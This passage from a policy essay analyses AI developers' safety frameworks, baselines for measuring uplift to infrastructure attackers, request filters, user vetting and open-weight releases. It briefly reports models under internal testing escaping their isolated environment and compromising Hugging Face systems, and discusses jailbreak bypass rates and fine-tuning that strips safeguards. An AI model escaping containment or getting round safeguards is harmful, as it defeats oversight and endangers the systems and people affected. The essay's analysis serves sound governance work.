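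These frameworks now have some legal force. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show compliance by signing a code of practice that requires a framework. Because California enforces whatever the company wrote, a developer can choose a generous baseline and still do what its framework says. Stelling and colleagues also note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

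They also scored the 2025 versions of 12 frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic had the highest, at 34%. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" often made it hard to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept a commitment.

### Many small steps

Suppose 10% of novices can complete a task with a search engine alone, and a company reviews any model that adds more than five percentage points to what people can already do. The company then releases ten models, each adding four points.

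| Release | Success rate | Gain over the previous model | Gain over search alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 4 points | 4 points |
| 2 | 18% | 4 points | 8 points |
| 5 | 30% | 4 points | 20 points |
| 10 | 50% | 4 points | 40 points |

The success rate rises fivefold without the company ever holding a review. Trials of ordinary size wouldn't alert the company either, because they can't reliably detect a four-point step. But a trial with 100 people in each arm would easily detect the 40-point gain over search alone, with a confidence interval of roughly 29 to 51 points.

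This can happen unintentionally, and across companies as well as within one. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards collectively. The two agencies with identical maps have the same problem, since each keeps its copy public because the other does. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them, but only if OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the competitor and doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk.

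A fixed baseline prevents the drift, but it credits a new model with help that people already have. Suppose anyone can download a model that brings novices to 40%, and a company is about to release a weaker one that brings them to 35%. Measured against search alone, the new model adds 25 points. Withholding it wouldn't stop attackers, who would use the better model, but it would deprive ordinary customers of a product. A fixed baseline also gets harder to reproduce every year, as more people have never worked without AI.

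I think the reply is right about a single release, but it isn't a reason to drop the fixed figure. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know what withholding it would change, and only a current baseline can show that. A water utility deciding how much to spend on protection needs to know how capable attackers have become in total, regardless of which release was responsible. The reply also holds only if the help that already exists can't be withdrawn. That is true of open-weight models, but a competitor's hosted model belongs in the current baseline only until the competitor or a regulator withdraws it.

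Developers could report both figures from one trial with three arms. Participants in the fixed arm would use a search tool without AI and an archived set of documents with a stated date. For the current arm, developers would name the models participants had. Developers would also need two triggers for review, one for a large gain over current tools and one for the total gain over the fixed baseline. With a review every 20 points over that baseline, the company in the example would have paused for review at releases 5 and 10. It could still go ahead or move the fixed date, but it would have to do either publicly.

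Meta promises to publish results for comparable models alongside its own, and for human experts where it has them. These results would help readers judge marginal uplift, but neither comparison measures how much more novices can do with AI than they could before they had it.

### Data, answers and access

Restricting data works against every tool an attacker might use, including models that don't exist yet, so officials don't have to reassess the restriction with each model release. But it also takes the data away from everyone else, and it works only while no other copy is public. That is rarely true of location data and more often true of a finished consequence analysis.

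A developer can instead leave the data alone and restrict how the model uses it by training the model to refuse some requests and running filters on the rest. This can leave most legitimate users unaffected. But a county planner who asks which hospitals would lose power in a flood needs much the same analysis as an attacker. Meta acknowledges that offensive and defensive cyber requests are hard to separate and that filters can block too much.

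Filters also let some dangerous requests through. Meta's example of a model it would accept for biology responds safely to at least 80% of dangerous requests in ordinary use and 40% when someone uses known tricks to get round the safeguards. If each attempt were independent, a person using those tricks would have about a 94% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer in three tries. Attempts aren't independent, and one unsafe answer isn't a completed attack, but a filter of that quality mainly stops people who give up easily.

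Aggregation is also a problem for filters, because a filter that checks requests one at a time can allow every step of a sensitive analysis. A filter that checks a whole conversation or account is more likely to detect the analysis, but someone can spread the work over several accounts or several companies' models.

The third option is to limit who can use the model. The developer then judges each person or organisation once, instead of guessing the intent behind every question, and can close the account later. This restricts only customers, though. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an incident that vetting customers would not have prevented, in which models under internal testing, with reduced safeguards, got out of their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

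### Vetted for a document, vetted for a model

The US has vetted people before giving them sensitive grid data since 2003, and AI companies now do something similar. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, to let them secure their software. In November it released one underlying model in two forms, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

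FERC and AI companies that vet users for strong models both accept that some outsiders need the sensitive version, and both decide based on who is asking and why. The comparison is limited because a grid document has fixed contents. FERC knows what it is releasing, and an engineer who receives data on one region learns nothing about another. A company that approves a user for a strong model is approving work it hasn't seen, on any system the user chooses.

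In another respect, the model is easier to control than a file. Once FERC has sent out a file, it can demand it back but can't be sure that no copy remains. A developer that hosts its own model can log what a customer does and cut off access the same day, although the customer keeps whatever they have already produced.

The protection may also last longer for a confidential engineering study than for a strong model. The study may have no substitute for years, but AISI found the best open-weight models only months behind on hacking tasks. Vetting therefore gives defenders some months to find and fix flaws, and is worthwhile only if they use that time.

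Finally, Congress wrote the grid rules into law, with fines for recipients who break them, but an AI company writes its own admission criteria, can change them at any time, and earns money from the people it admits. I expect this to matter most to applicants with little money or influence, who may have nobody to appeal to.

### Who bears the cost

Small utilities are the clearest example of defenders that early access programmes could miss. Meta's plans for a model with dangerous cyber abilities include giving defenders early access, and its examples are major software providers, widely used open-source projects and security services. A rural water company is none of these, and may have no one who knows that such a programme exists. Developers could reach more of these utilities by vetting the contractors and state agencies that already work for them, instead of waiting for thousands of separate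 applications.

The closure of HIFLD Open already sent emergency planners searching for data. A model could help them search, but they lose time if it refuses questions about what fails when a substation floods. Independent researchers may have the right skills but no employer to vouch for them. Stricter vetting of outsiders would also have made it harder for people like Hines and colleagues to show that simple network models can mislead.

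Uplift figures rarely include these downsides. Microsoft, however, requires anyone recommending a model's release to argue that its marginal benefits outweigh its remaining risk. Meta devotes a section to benefits but concedes they are hard to quantify, much as RAND found with maps twenty years earlier.

### Why an open-weight release is final

Open-weight models avoid many of these problems. A utility can run one on its own computers without sending confidential grid records to an outside company, and a researcher can use one without anyone's approval. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but once people have their own copies, it can't take them back, see how people use them, or make anyone install a safer version.

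Users can also remove the safeguards. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites work in which further training on as few as ten unrelated examples undid methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Modifying the largest models takes money and expertise, but once one skilled team has done it, everyone else can download the result.

Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data is a more lasting safeguard, because a model can't be made to recall what it never learned. But this helps less with infrastructure than with biology. According to the framework, such a model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies later, and a person analysing a public network can supply the records and textbooks. The model contributes general skill in mathematics, programming and engineering, which no developer would leave out.

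An open-weight release also affects assessments of other developers' models. When uplift is measured against a current baseline, each open release makes the next closed model look safer, as the comparison with open-weight models did in the Frenos tests, even though attackers as a group are better equipped than before.

### Proposals from late 2026

The California and EU laws and the rules on grid data are in force. The companies' frameworks are in use, but the companies can change them as long as they still meet the requirements of those laws. The documents below are nonbinding recommendations.

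Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI published the open-weight framework in November. They want developers to set lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones, and to test both the version they release and the version a well-funded attacker could make by retraining it. Models would fall into three zones. Developers could release green models openly right away, would release yellow ones in stages or to approved users, and would hold back red ones until they had reassessed the risk.

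Their example of a staged release is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3. Z.AI first had vetted security partners test the model, then widened access, and published the parameters only after finishing its safety evaluations. A developer can stop a staged release at any point before publishing the parameters, but after that it can't be undone, as with any other open release.

The framework addresses the moving baseline by recommending that developers periodically review the cumulative trend in risk, since small increases can compound across releases that each look acceptable. But it also bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best current closed models, with lighter checks for models well below them. Those closed models keep improving, so a release that gets light checks next year could be stronger than one that needed the fullest checks this year. A fixed reference point would correct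 this, but the framework doesn't set one.

In its October blueprint, OpenAI asks governments to help defenders find and fix weaknesses before offensive abilities spread. It argues that defenders have a brief advantage while the strongest models remain restricted. It also wants legal security duties for developers, hosting services, and the organisations and people who use the models. OpenAI sells models to defenders, but its argument doesn't depend on that. If vetting delays that spread by only months, somebody has to organise the repairs in that time.

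In *Load-Bearing* (Carnegie Endowment, 3 December 2026), Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky start from the infrastructure instead of the attacker, examining the AI that utilities and transport operators are building into their own systems. They compare it with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting equipment to the internet and took on security problems they still have. They want operators and governments to add resilience measures before the new systems become too expensive to change.

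That concern is mostly separate from uplift, but some of the same measures address both. A utility that can keep water flowing when its control software fails is better off whether the cause was a faulty model, a skilled hacker or a novice with a chatbot. It can also start preparing for such failures without first settling which baseline is correct.
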